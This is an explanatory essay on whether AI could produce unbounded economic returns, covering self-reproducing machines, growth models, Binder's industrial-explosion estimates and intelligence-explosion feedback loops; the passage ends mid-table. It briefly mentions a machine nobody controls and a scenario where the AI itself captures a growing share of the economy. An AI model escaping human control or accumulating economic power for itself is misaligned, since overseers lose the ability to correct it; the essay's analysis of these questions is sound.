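# Could the returns from advanced AI be unbounded, and who would want to control them?

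## What it would mean for the returns from AI to be unbounded

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. It could affect economic growth very differently from earlier machines. A loom or a tractor raises what a worker can produce, but people still have to design, build and repair the next one. An AI system that could design, build and maintain its own successors, and the machines they run on, would not need people to do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the result as an industrial base that grows itself, in which AI-controlled robots extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories, power plants and chip plants for the next round.

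Some people draw a stronger conclusion from this. They hold that the owner of such a system could gain wealth and power without any practical limit, and that rich and powerful actors therefore already have reason to want control of it. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. AI can do the work of designing, building and maintaining AI systems and the machines they run on.
2. Production therefore compounds, because output goes back into more and better machines.
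3. Nothing stops the compounding soon.
4. The owner of the AI keeps much of the gain.
5. Actors who believe all this try to get control of the technology.

Each premise can fail on its own. If AI designs superb chips but human technicians still have to keep the chip plants running, the technicians limit the pace. AI might improve itself but get less from each round than it put in, which Yudkowsky (2013) calls an "intelligence fizzle" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Compounding might begin and then stall because of whatever remains "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion, Jones and Jones put it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. And growth might be extremely fast while competition between AI companies passes nearly all the benefit to their customers. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give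 all four together about a 41% chance.

The premise about actors seeking control is different because it depends on what people believe. A government that expects unlimited returns will compete for AI even if the expectation is wrong. So competition for control is weak evidence that the returns are unbounded, and it might continue even after a proof that they are bounded.

### Where the idea comes from

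Two of the ideas go back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine seems to need a description of itself that includes the description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains his solution. A building unit reads a tape and constructs the machine that the tape describes. A copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the duplicate goes into the new machine. A control unit coordinates the two steps. Changes to the tape pass to the offspring, so a machine can have descendants more capable than itself. The design had no energy supply or means of self-maintenance, so it does not address much of the first premise.

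Von Neumann also contributed to economics. His *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, reprinted in 1971, describes an economy that makes goods "in the first place from each other", as when steel goes into machines that make steel. Peskin's *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (2019) describes the model as a collection of processes that turn goods into other goods, without distinguishing producers from consumers. The fastest rate at which such an economy can expand with given methods is now called the von Neumann growth rate.

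Besides being copied, AI systems could design better AI systems, as the British mathematician Irving John Good argued. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and then asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected "explosive" progress to follow, meaning progress far faster than any science had seen, and he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the famous version of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow,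 and people would never need to invent anything else.

Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As a Gizmodo article points out, people who quote the passage usually leave this out, and Yudkowsky's quotation stops just before it. The condition matters here because a machine that nobody controls has no owner in any useful sense, even if someone legally owns it. In his 1962 essay, Good also recommended that there should eventually be a single such machine, under the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict.

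His predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and he later called it "more probable than not" that it would arrive within the twentieth century. His argument doesn't depend on these dates, but the errors are a reason to treat whether compounding can happen and when it might happen as separate questions.

### Doubling times, and why labour limits growth

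A quantity that grows at a rate *g* per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation, so a quantity growing at 3% doubles in about 23 years. The approximation is less accurate at high rates, giving 2.3 years for 30% growth when the correct answer is 2.6.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Growth over a century |
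|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (roughly today's world economy) | 23 years | 234 years | 19-fold |
| 15% | 5 years | 49 years | 1.2 million-fold |
| 30% (the threshold for "explosive growth") | 2.6 years | 26 years | 250 billion-fold |

The formula works for any period, including an hour. In *The Last Invention of Man*, a short story by Max Tegmark in Nautilus, a company secretly uses its AI to do online piecework and earns 9% an hour, which doubles its money every eight hours. Soon the company has taken so much of the available work that it can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real AI. But the arithmetic is right, and it's realistic that the growth ends because the market runs out, even though the AI keeps getting better.

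Real economies have grown far more slowly than this, and labour is a large part of the reason. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that capital accumulates with output and labour does not. A country can set aside part of this year's production as next year's machines, but not as next year's workers. As long as machines need people to run them, adding more machines than the workforce can use raises output little, and the scarcity of labour limits the total. Rich countries have kept growing mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year.

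Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *Y* is output, *K* the stock of machines, *L* the number of workers, *B* what each worker produces, and *A* the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If people reinvest a share *s* of what the machines make, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. Labour has dropped out of the growth rate. With *A* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the machines grow by 30% a year. With *A* = 0.1 and the rest unchanged, they wear out faster than they reproduce and the stock shrinks, so full automation doesn't guarantee growth if the machines are slow builders or break down quickly.

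Trammell and Korinek find that under almost any standard assumptions, growth would accelerate dramatically after full automation, but they do not estimate how likely full automation is.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People use the word for at least three different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Unbounded returns can mean endless growth. An economy that grew by 30% a year forever would eventually pass any given level of output, yet its output would be finite on every date. Accelerating growth doesn't change that. In one of Trammell and Korinek's cases, robots also get better at building robots, so their number doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on. After ten years there are about 40 million times as many robots as at the start, which is still a finite number.

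It can also mean infinite output by a definite date. For that, the growth rate has to rise steeply enough as output rises. Suppose growth starts at 3% and the rate doubles every time output doubles. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4. The intervals halve each time, so infinitely many of them fit into 33 years:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*(0) / (1 − 0.03*t*)

At *t* = 33.3 the denominator reaches zero. Aghion and colleagues use the word "singularity" for unbounded intelligence or growth in finite time. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so an equation with this result must leave out some resource that runs short before then. The result can still be informative about the preceding years.

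"Unbounded" can also mean that the ceiling is too high to affect anyone's plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that humanity's energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If output needed energy in fixed proportion, and industry could somehow use all of that light, output could rise to about 10,000 times today's level. Trammell and Korinek's figure for sunlight at the surface, somewhat over 5,000 times current energy use, is of the same order. Growing 10,000-fold would take about 310 years at 3% a year, or 35 years at 30%.

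Returns on a finite planet can have a high ceiling, but they can't grow forever. Endless growth may be a fair approximation for the first few decades, but an economy growing at 30% a year would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth within a working lifetime, unless people found ways to get much more out of each unit of energy or collected more energy in space.

### The owner's return and everyone's return

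The size of the returns from AI doesn't determine who gets rich. The social return of a technology is what everyone together gains from it, and the private return is what its owner gains. The two can differ greatly. Farming became far more productive over the twentieth century, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, and agriculture now produces less than one percent of US GDP.

Economic models of AI differ on who receives the gains. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, point out that in standard models, the whole productivity gain goes to wages over a long enough horizon, because firms can always build more machines and competition pushes the return on capital back to its usual level. That result assumes production still needs workers. When Trammell and Korinek drop this assumption, the share of income going to labour falls towards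 zero. But if land or some other resource in fixed supply then becomes the bottleneck, income shifts to its owners. In the transformative scenario of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and income from AI services shrinks relative to income from that capital. The same paper considers a variant in which the AI itself, rather than any human owner, captures a growing share of the economy. Output may grow very fast in all of these cases, but an investor who holds shares in an AI developer and owns no land, robots or power plants could do well in some of them and poorly in others.

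MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that AGI could raise interest rates along with expected profits, and higher rates make future profits worth less to investors today. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 now at an interest rate of 5%, and about $16 at 20%. In the equation above, the interest rate ends up equal to *A*, so a higher *A* makes machines multiply faster but also makes each dollar of future profit worth less today.

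An owner might want control as well as profit. Control rights are the legal or practical power to decide how an AI system or company is used, and someone with no claim on the profits can hold them. For example, a government may own no shares in an AI company but be able to order its data centre to shut down, while a person with non-voting shares receives dividends but has no say in decisions. Good's United Nations machine was a proposal about control that left out who would collect the income. In the Nautilus story, the chief executive warns his team that powerful governments would try to shut the project down or steal its code if they found out about it. Such a theft would transfer control regardless of who was legally entitled to the profits.

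An actor who mainly wants power could seek control of AI even if it earned only ordinary profits. And a legal claim on vast profits is worth little if the people who control the system are powerful enough to refuse to pay.

### How far AI has come

Definitions of AGI vary in ways that affect the argument. Trammell and Korinek define it as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse require it to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Neither definition includes cost, so the one used here adds it. An AI that met both standards but charged $500 an hour for the work of a $50-an-hour analyst would replace hardly anyone. High costs may only delay the replacement of workers, however. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do all work at some price, rising wages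 will eventually make them worth building.

As of December 2026, AI does a wide and growing range of cognitive work, including parts of scientific research, but production still depends on human labour. Writing in September for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues found that AI use had grown rapidly while its effects on the labour market remained fairly muted. They think this is equally consistent with the effects staying small and with the effects having barely begun. In their most extreme scenario, whose probability they do not estimate, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US GDP grows by 15% a year. That growth would be extraordinary, but it is still half the threshold for explosive growth.

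That scenario stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Robots have been improving more slowly than software. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse judged general-purpose robots to be about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". An AGI could design its successors without hands, but building and maintaining them is physical work. Until robots can do that work, the AGI would have to direct human workers.

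## Machines that build and maintain more machines

An economy with no human workers could grow only as fast as its machines could make more machines. One can estimate that speed without guessing about future inventions by assuming that production methods stay as they are today, except that robots and AI do all the work people do now.

### The arithmetic of self-reproduction

Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which serves both as raw material and as machinery. Call *a* the share of output that production uses up as inputs, *k* the capital it takes to make one unit of output a year, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. A unit of capital makes 1/*k* units of output a year, and (1 − *a*)/*k* remains after inputs. Some of that replaces worn-out capital. If all the rest becomes new capital, the economy grows at the rate

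*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

With *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, each machine makes two units a year, uses up one and loses a tenth of itself, so *g* is 0.9 a year. New capital starts work as soon as it exists, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*, or about nine months. Over a full year, output grows by 146% rather than 90%, because the new machines also build machines. Growth rates below in the form "0.6 a year" are also continuous.

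If people consume half of what is left after replacing worn-out machines, the growth rate halves to 0.45 and the doubling time rises to about 18 months. Faster wear can slow growth more. If robots can assemble machines but can't repair them, and machines that would have lasted ten years last one, *d* rises from 0.1 to 1. The whole surplus then goes to replacing machines, and an economy that was doubling every nine months stops growing.

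Growth also depends on how early new equipment starts work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares using a factory's copy only once it is complete with using each part as soon as it is ready. The first method gives two factories' worth of equipment at the end of a cycle. If the copy comes into use in two halves, the total is 2.25, because the first half has already spent half a cycle building. With smaller and smaller pieces, the total approaches *e*, about 2.72. After 20 cycles, the first method gives about one million factories' worth of equipment, and using very small pieces immediately gives about 485 million.

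### An estimate from US industry

Real economies make thousands of goods, each from a different mixture of the others. Governments publish input-output tables that record what every industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry holds, how fast it wears out and how many hours it runs. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, every good goes to one of three uses:

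*x* = *Ux* + *Wx* + *gCx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ux* is what the industries use up as inputs, *Wx* is what replaces their worn-out capital, and *Cx* is the capital they hold, so *gCx* is the new capital they need to grow at the rate *g*. With only one good, *U*, *W* and *C* become the numbers *a*, *dk* and *k*, and the equation becomes the earlier formula. With many goods, only one set of proportions lets every industry grow at the same rate with nothing left over. That rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy can sustain.

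Those proportions are very different from today's. Machinery is about 1% of US output and would have to be 17%. Construction would rise from 5% to nearly 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Consumer goods would shrink to almost nothing because they aren't used to build factories.

Binder finds that if the machines' labour cost nothing, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year with plants running as they do now, a doubling every 1.1 years. Running plants around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, would raise the rate to 0.85. If no machine ever stopped, it would be 1.38, a doubling every six months. He expects a robot economy's growth rate to be between 0.85 and 1.38. These figures assume that a machine wears out equally fast however hard it is run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would fall by only about 2.5 percentage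 points. The same method gives comparable results for other rich countries.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* in 2025. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the physical work, and later nanotechnology speeds everything up again. They estimate that robots could double their numbers in about a year once they do the physical work, the situation Binder also models.

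All of these figures are conditional on full automation. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right. Binder himself thinks economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right.

### What robots and computing would cost

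Robots cost money and must be built before they can work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AGI would lead to capable robots, because an AI that can do every remote job must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, and so could also operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This is good evidence that machines can do skilled work under competent control, but weaker evidence that the work would be cheap, because, as Binder says, remote control was only worthwhile where a person couldn't be present.

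A humanoid robot contains roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current price of a full-size one in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, at low volumes and with a lot of custom engineering. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Binder's central assumption is a price of $30,000. A robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so at that price it pays for itself in six weeks. At $200,000 it would take about nine months, which is still quick for industrial equipment. Both payback times assume that the robot keeps pace with a person and rarely breaks down.

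The cost of computing power for the AI that controls the robot is much more uncertain. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are enough to match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips, costing about $425,000 with its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says the server would pay for itself in about a week, although the same figures imply nearly three weeks if labour costs $30 an hour. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If matching a worker took a hundred times as much computing, the server would replace one or two people and take more than five years to pay for itself.

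In the model, robots are extra capital that each industry must hold, and computing is an extra input that it must buy. At the central prices, they lower the emergency growth rate only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79. In Binder's table, making both ten times as expensive lowers the rate to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen. That is still extremely fast, but the price of machine labour matters more than Binder's article suggests when it says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips "would not impact the growth rate significantly".

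### Delays, depletion and consumption

A factory under construction produces nothing while the rest of the economy keeps compounding. Suppose each unit of capital makes *b* units of new capital a year, and each new unit starts work after a delay of *T* years. Then growth satisfies

*g* = *b* × *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup>

With *b* = 0.8 and no delay, the economy grows at 0.8 a year. A six-month delay cuts this to 0.59, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.38. Long delays also reduce the gain from better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling *b* to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54.

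Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut this to three to six months. The average delay is about half the construction time, because the last materials arrive just before the factory opens. In his full model, a one-year delay for buildings alone lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49.

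Faster growth also means digging up worse ore. For most metals this is a small problem, since mining is about 1% of output. Copper is a bigger problem. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital means mining about that much again. Miners would have to move to poorer deposits, and the equipment they need for each tonne of copper would double or triple over the first several doublings of capital. Although it takes up more space, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, which limits the damage a copper shortage could do.

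Oil would run short first, because building the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. So Binder also calculates the growth rate of an economy that runs entirely on electricity. At the costs projected for 2030, he gets 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 with fossil fuels. Four hours of storage wouldn't power a factory through the night, so 0.45 may be too high for an economy that relies on solar power with today's technology.

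*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines the deductions one after another. The last row uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Plants run as today | Around the clock, with maintenance | No machine ever stops | Doubling time, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
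| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

Consumption makes by far the biggest difference. With every deduction and plants running as they do today, growth is about 26% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth. In the middle case it is 38%. Binder means the third row to cover a switch to renewable power, but it lowers the middle case only to 0.70, while his separate estimate for solar power was 0.45. If delays and consumption reduced the solar figure by the same proportions, growth would be roughly 0.2 a year and the economy would double every three years or so.

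Even that is about seven times today's 3% growth rate, so whether the economy doubles in one year or three matters much less than whether machines can do all the work.

The table measures physical output, which Binder does not convert into GDP. When machines make more machines, goods keep getting cheaper, so the quantity of goods could double every year while their total price rose far more slowly. Someone who owned a fixed share of the machines would own twice as many each year, but would not necessarily be twice as rich.

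### Starting from today's economy

The US economy produces many haircuts and houses but few machine tools. Binder models the transition with a simpler set of tables covering 71 industries, in which an imaginary planner chooses where to invest. Machinery and metal production can double within months, because there is so little of either compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. It then doubles again in another two years.

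The first doubling takes between four and five years under most of the savings rates and construction delays that Binder considers plausible, and less than seven even if people save only 30% of output and new capital takes a year to come into use. Tearing down existing buildings and machinery for reuse saves a few months at most, because people are using most of them and the rest is largely housing. Physical goods would get more expensive in the early years, as investors bid against each other for machinery and builders. Binder thinks factories might hire more human workers during the boom.

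A small group could also start the process alone. In a simplified version of the model, investors put part of GDP each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Going from 13% to 0.1% means halving the investment seven times, and each halving adds roughly the time the automated sector takes to double.

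This may be the most important result in the series for the question of who would want control. A tenth of a percent of US GDP is about $30 billion a year, which a large company can afford. But in the simplified model, the new sector grows at its full rate from the first day. In practice, a single company would have to spend years buying chips, power equipment and specialised tools from suppliers in the ordinary economy who also have other customers, and a government could stop it at any point.

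### Other methods and better technology

Companies chose today's methods for a world where labour is expensive and interest rates are low. Replacing people with machines would change both. A mine wouldn't need offices, canteens or cabs for its truck drivers. Building machinery to last would also be a mistake. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billion-fold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine would do nearly all of its useful work when its share of total output was negligible.

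Old production methods could also become attractive again. Since 1947, the free-labour growth rate implied by US input-output tables has fallen by more than half. American industry raised output per worker by giving each worker more machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed less capital per ton of steel, so it would be the better choice if cheap robots could staff it. Combining such changes, Binder estimates growth of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This range is less certain than the earlier estimates because it depends on how flimsy equipment can be before it fails, and on comparisons between goods made decades apart. The most certain of the changes is removing what only human workers need, which on its own gives growth of 0.88 a year.

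New technology could allow faster growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines limits that would hold even with advanced engineering, and the tightest one Binder finds is energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, which means doubling in about a week. Solar power built with today's methods takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to make it, counting the whole supply chain.

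Binder designs a system that would do this far more quickly. The panels are a thin plastic film, something like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which machines unroll on the ground and staple down. They last a year instead of 25. With iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system repays its energy in 10.4 days. The factories that make it took energy to build as well, and in a fast-growing economy they are young and haven't yet earned it back. For this design, growth per day satisfies

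*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The 154 represents the energy needed to build the factories. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. If building factories took no energy, the doubling time would be about a week. Construction and processing delays raise it from 13 days to 16, and the other designs he considers double every 9 to 23 days.

These are upper limits on speed, and the real economy might grow far more slowly. One of the battery's catalysts has run for only hundreds of hours so far and would have to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out once the system produced about five times the power the world uses now, although iodine can also be extracted from seawater and other panel designs could avoid caesium. More importantly, energy is only the first limit. In Binder's model of present-day production, making energy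 free raises growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit it. He says that robots and silicon chips might limit growth more than energy does, and that their long supply chains are difficult to analyse from first principles. So the work on solar power shows that energy wouldn't rule out doubling in weeks, but it doesn't settle whether something else would.

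### Attempts to design a self-reproducing factory

Input-output tables describe a whole economy that reproduces itself. Engineers have also tried to design smaller systems that could reproduce themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes one such system, a factory for the Moon that a NASA summer study worked on in 1980. A "seed" of 100 tons would land and unpack itself. Some of its robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs and others would dig. One part of the factory would extract metals and chemicals from the soil, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines, all under a canopy of solar cells.

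Freitas and Merkle report that the NASA team assumed the seed would reproduce in one year, partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. After doubling every year for ten years, the factory would be about a thousand times its original size and generate 2 gigawatts. Binder calculated the same one-year figure, but the match adds no support because the NASA team assumed theirs.

The NASA work is more useful on the problem engineers call closure. A factory has closure if it can make everything it is made of, in large enough quantities and fast enough. For each part the factory can't make, the designer has to add a machine that makes it, and the factory must then be able to make that machine's parts too. The NASA team aimed for 100% closure in materials and parts by designing out exotic elements, and set aside 7 of the seed's 100 tons for making chips, but nobody has built the factory.

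Other studies of manufacturing in space reached between 90% and 96%. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people need but can't make themselves. Microchips are the main example. Freitas and Merkle explain that it takes tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, so a small factory that made its own would consist largely of chip-making equipment. Ball bearings and precision instruments are also vitamin parts.

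Two examples suggest that full closure is possible in principle. All the factories in the United States together can evidently make more factories. In the early twentieth century, Henry Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber and turned them into finished cars, making nearly every part itself. But River Rouge did not make another River Rouge, and the US economy uses millions of people. These examples show that machines and people together can make almost anything, but they do not show that a compact set of machines could do it alone.

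The Autofac, a more recent design by the engineer Carl Feynman, aims for only partial closure. It is a 50-kilogram shed of about one cubic metre that contains robot arms and small machine tools, run by an AI in a distant data centre. It builds a copy of itself in about five weeks from a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. Feynman bases this figure on an estimate that a machinist would need a year to build all the equipment in a machine shop. Tools a fifth of normal size have a fifth as far to move, so they work five times as fast. The Autofac also runs four times as many hours as a person, but he assumes its arms are clumsy and take twice as long. A year divided by 20 and multiplied by two is just over five weeks.

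Steel makes up 92% of what an Autofac needs by weight, and lubricants and cutting fluid another 6%. The last 2% includes the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. In Feynman's plan, Autofacs would eventually build their own steel mills and wind turbines, and a single machine would have a billion descendants in three years. Each would still need a starter pack of about one kilogram of electronics and other parts that Autofacs can't make, or a million tonnes in all. The output of ordinary chip factories would therefore limit how fast Autofacs could multiply.

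Self-copying machines also face an economic objection. Manufacturers use carbide cutting tools and moulded plastic because these are cheaper than the steel equivalents. A machine that avoids them so that it can copy itself will usually be worse at making everything else. A commenter on *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, an earlier proposal of this kind, compares such robots to 3D printers, which haven't undercut mass-produced plastic goods because large factories use specialised equipment. This objection is strong against small self-copying machines that have to compete with existing industry. It is much weaker on the Moon, where shipping is expensive, and it doesn't apply to Binder's estimate, because his self-reproducing system is the whole industrial economy, including its specialised factories.

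Machines that exist today are much more limited. The RepRap, a 3D printer intended to copy itself, can print some of its own plastic parts, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*. Its circuits, motors and sensors come from elsewhere, and a person takes more than nine hours to assemble it. In August 2026 Binder described robots that could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for decades, but until recently engineers had to program each motion in advance. A former employee of a manufacturer that spent over a decade trying to automate its machining says the company managed unattended runs of six hours or more, but that some machines still needed frequent attention. This is one person's account, but it fits the earlier point that maintenance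 is often harder to automate than production because each fault is different.

### Would chips hold everything back?

Microchips are the hardest vitamin part, so they are an obvious candidate for the bottleneck in a larger economy too. Advanced chip plants take years to build and depend on a few suppliers of extremely complex machines. Readers of Binder's series have suggested that doubling advanced chip output every year would be very hard with current technology.

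In a forum reply under the name djbinder, he says that chip-making is too small a part of physical capital to hold back the rest, and that industry could make up for long delays by building more chip plants earlier. The delay formula implies that in an economy growing at 0.6 a year, capital that sits idle for three years costs about six times as much in lost growth as capital that starts work at once. Data centres account for only around 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, so a sixfold increase would bring them to about 3%, which the economy could bear.

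This works once an economy has been growing for a while and its needs are predictable, but less well for the first few doublings, when the plants that should have been started three years earlier don't exist. Binder also concedes that he hasn't investigated chips in detail, and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader industry in his tables. An average for "electronics" wouldn't show that one supplier of one machine can't expand. Older types of chip are easier to mass-produce and would be good enough for many robots, though not for the AI that controls them. Binder agrees that growth could slow a great deal if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, though he expects falling costs to fix this before long. Chips could well add years to the start of an industrial explosion, but they seem less likely to prevent one altogether, unless the computing needed to replace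 a worker stays far above Carlsmith's central estimate.

### Who would want all that output?

A lack of customers isn't a serious problem for the first few doublings, even though nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Most buyers in a self-reproducing economy are also producers rather than consumers. Steel goes into machines, which the owners of mines and steel mills buy so that they can have more machines later.

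But those owners must want something in the end. If people reinvested half of what they made, output would double every 20 months on Binder's figures. It would pass ten times today's level, a little over three doublings, less than six years after the economy had reached full speed. He expects companies and countries to keep reinvesting anyway, to avoid falling behind one another. If two countries start with equal capacity that can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the capacity of the second after two years.

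Beyond a certain point, growth would depend on owners having rivals or unlimited ambitions, such as settling other planets or arming without end. Owners who were satisfied with a tenfold increase and had no rivals to fear could stop reinvesting long before they ran out of metal or sunlight.

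## AI that improves its own design

The robot economies in the last section double at a steady rate because their methods stay the same. But research changes methods. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI lets it do more research, so the doubling time might shrink.

Further improvements might also become harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from the web pages that language models train on, an easy gain that nobody can make twice. So progress accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. Yudkowsky posed roughly this problem in 2013, with little data on either side, and economists have since reduced it to a single number.

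### When progress speeds up

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. Let *I* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. A common assumption is that

*S* = *I*<sup>*r*</sup>

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. It is the number of times *S* doubles when *I* doubles once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort per year is proportional to *S*. Each doubling of *S* needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the doubling before it, but twice as many researchers are now supplying that effort. The new doubling therefore takes

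2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the previous one.

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and the tenth takes almost five times as long as the first.

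A machine that can design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. If *r* is 0.8, the machine can keep designing better machines, but progress slows down.

When *r* is above 1, the equations give a finite-time singularity, in which software becomes infinitely good by a definite date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on assuming that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new AI system before the system can do any research. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite, however large the improvements are.

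Training a leading model takes about three months, so 20 rounds of training could fit into five years. If each round doubled the efficiency of the software, it would end up about a million times more efficient.

A singularity requires the time each round takes to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord describes a 1985 model of this kind by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An *r* above 1 is therefore a reason to expect progress to accelerate for a while, perhaps enormously, but not to expect infinite output. And *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually run into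 the limits of computation.

### Three feedback loops

AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and gives rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work in each.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds for this loop alone | Odds with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
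| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to change factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | 75% |
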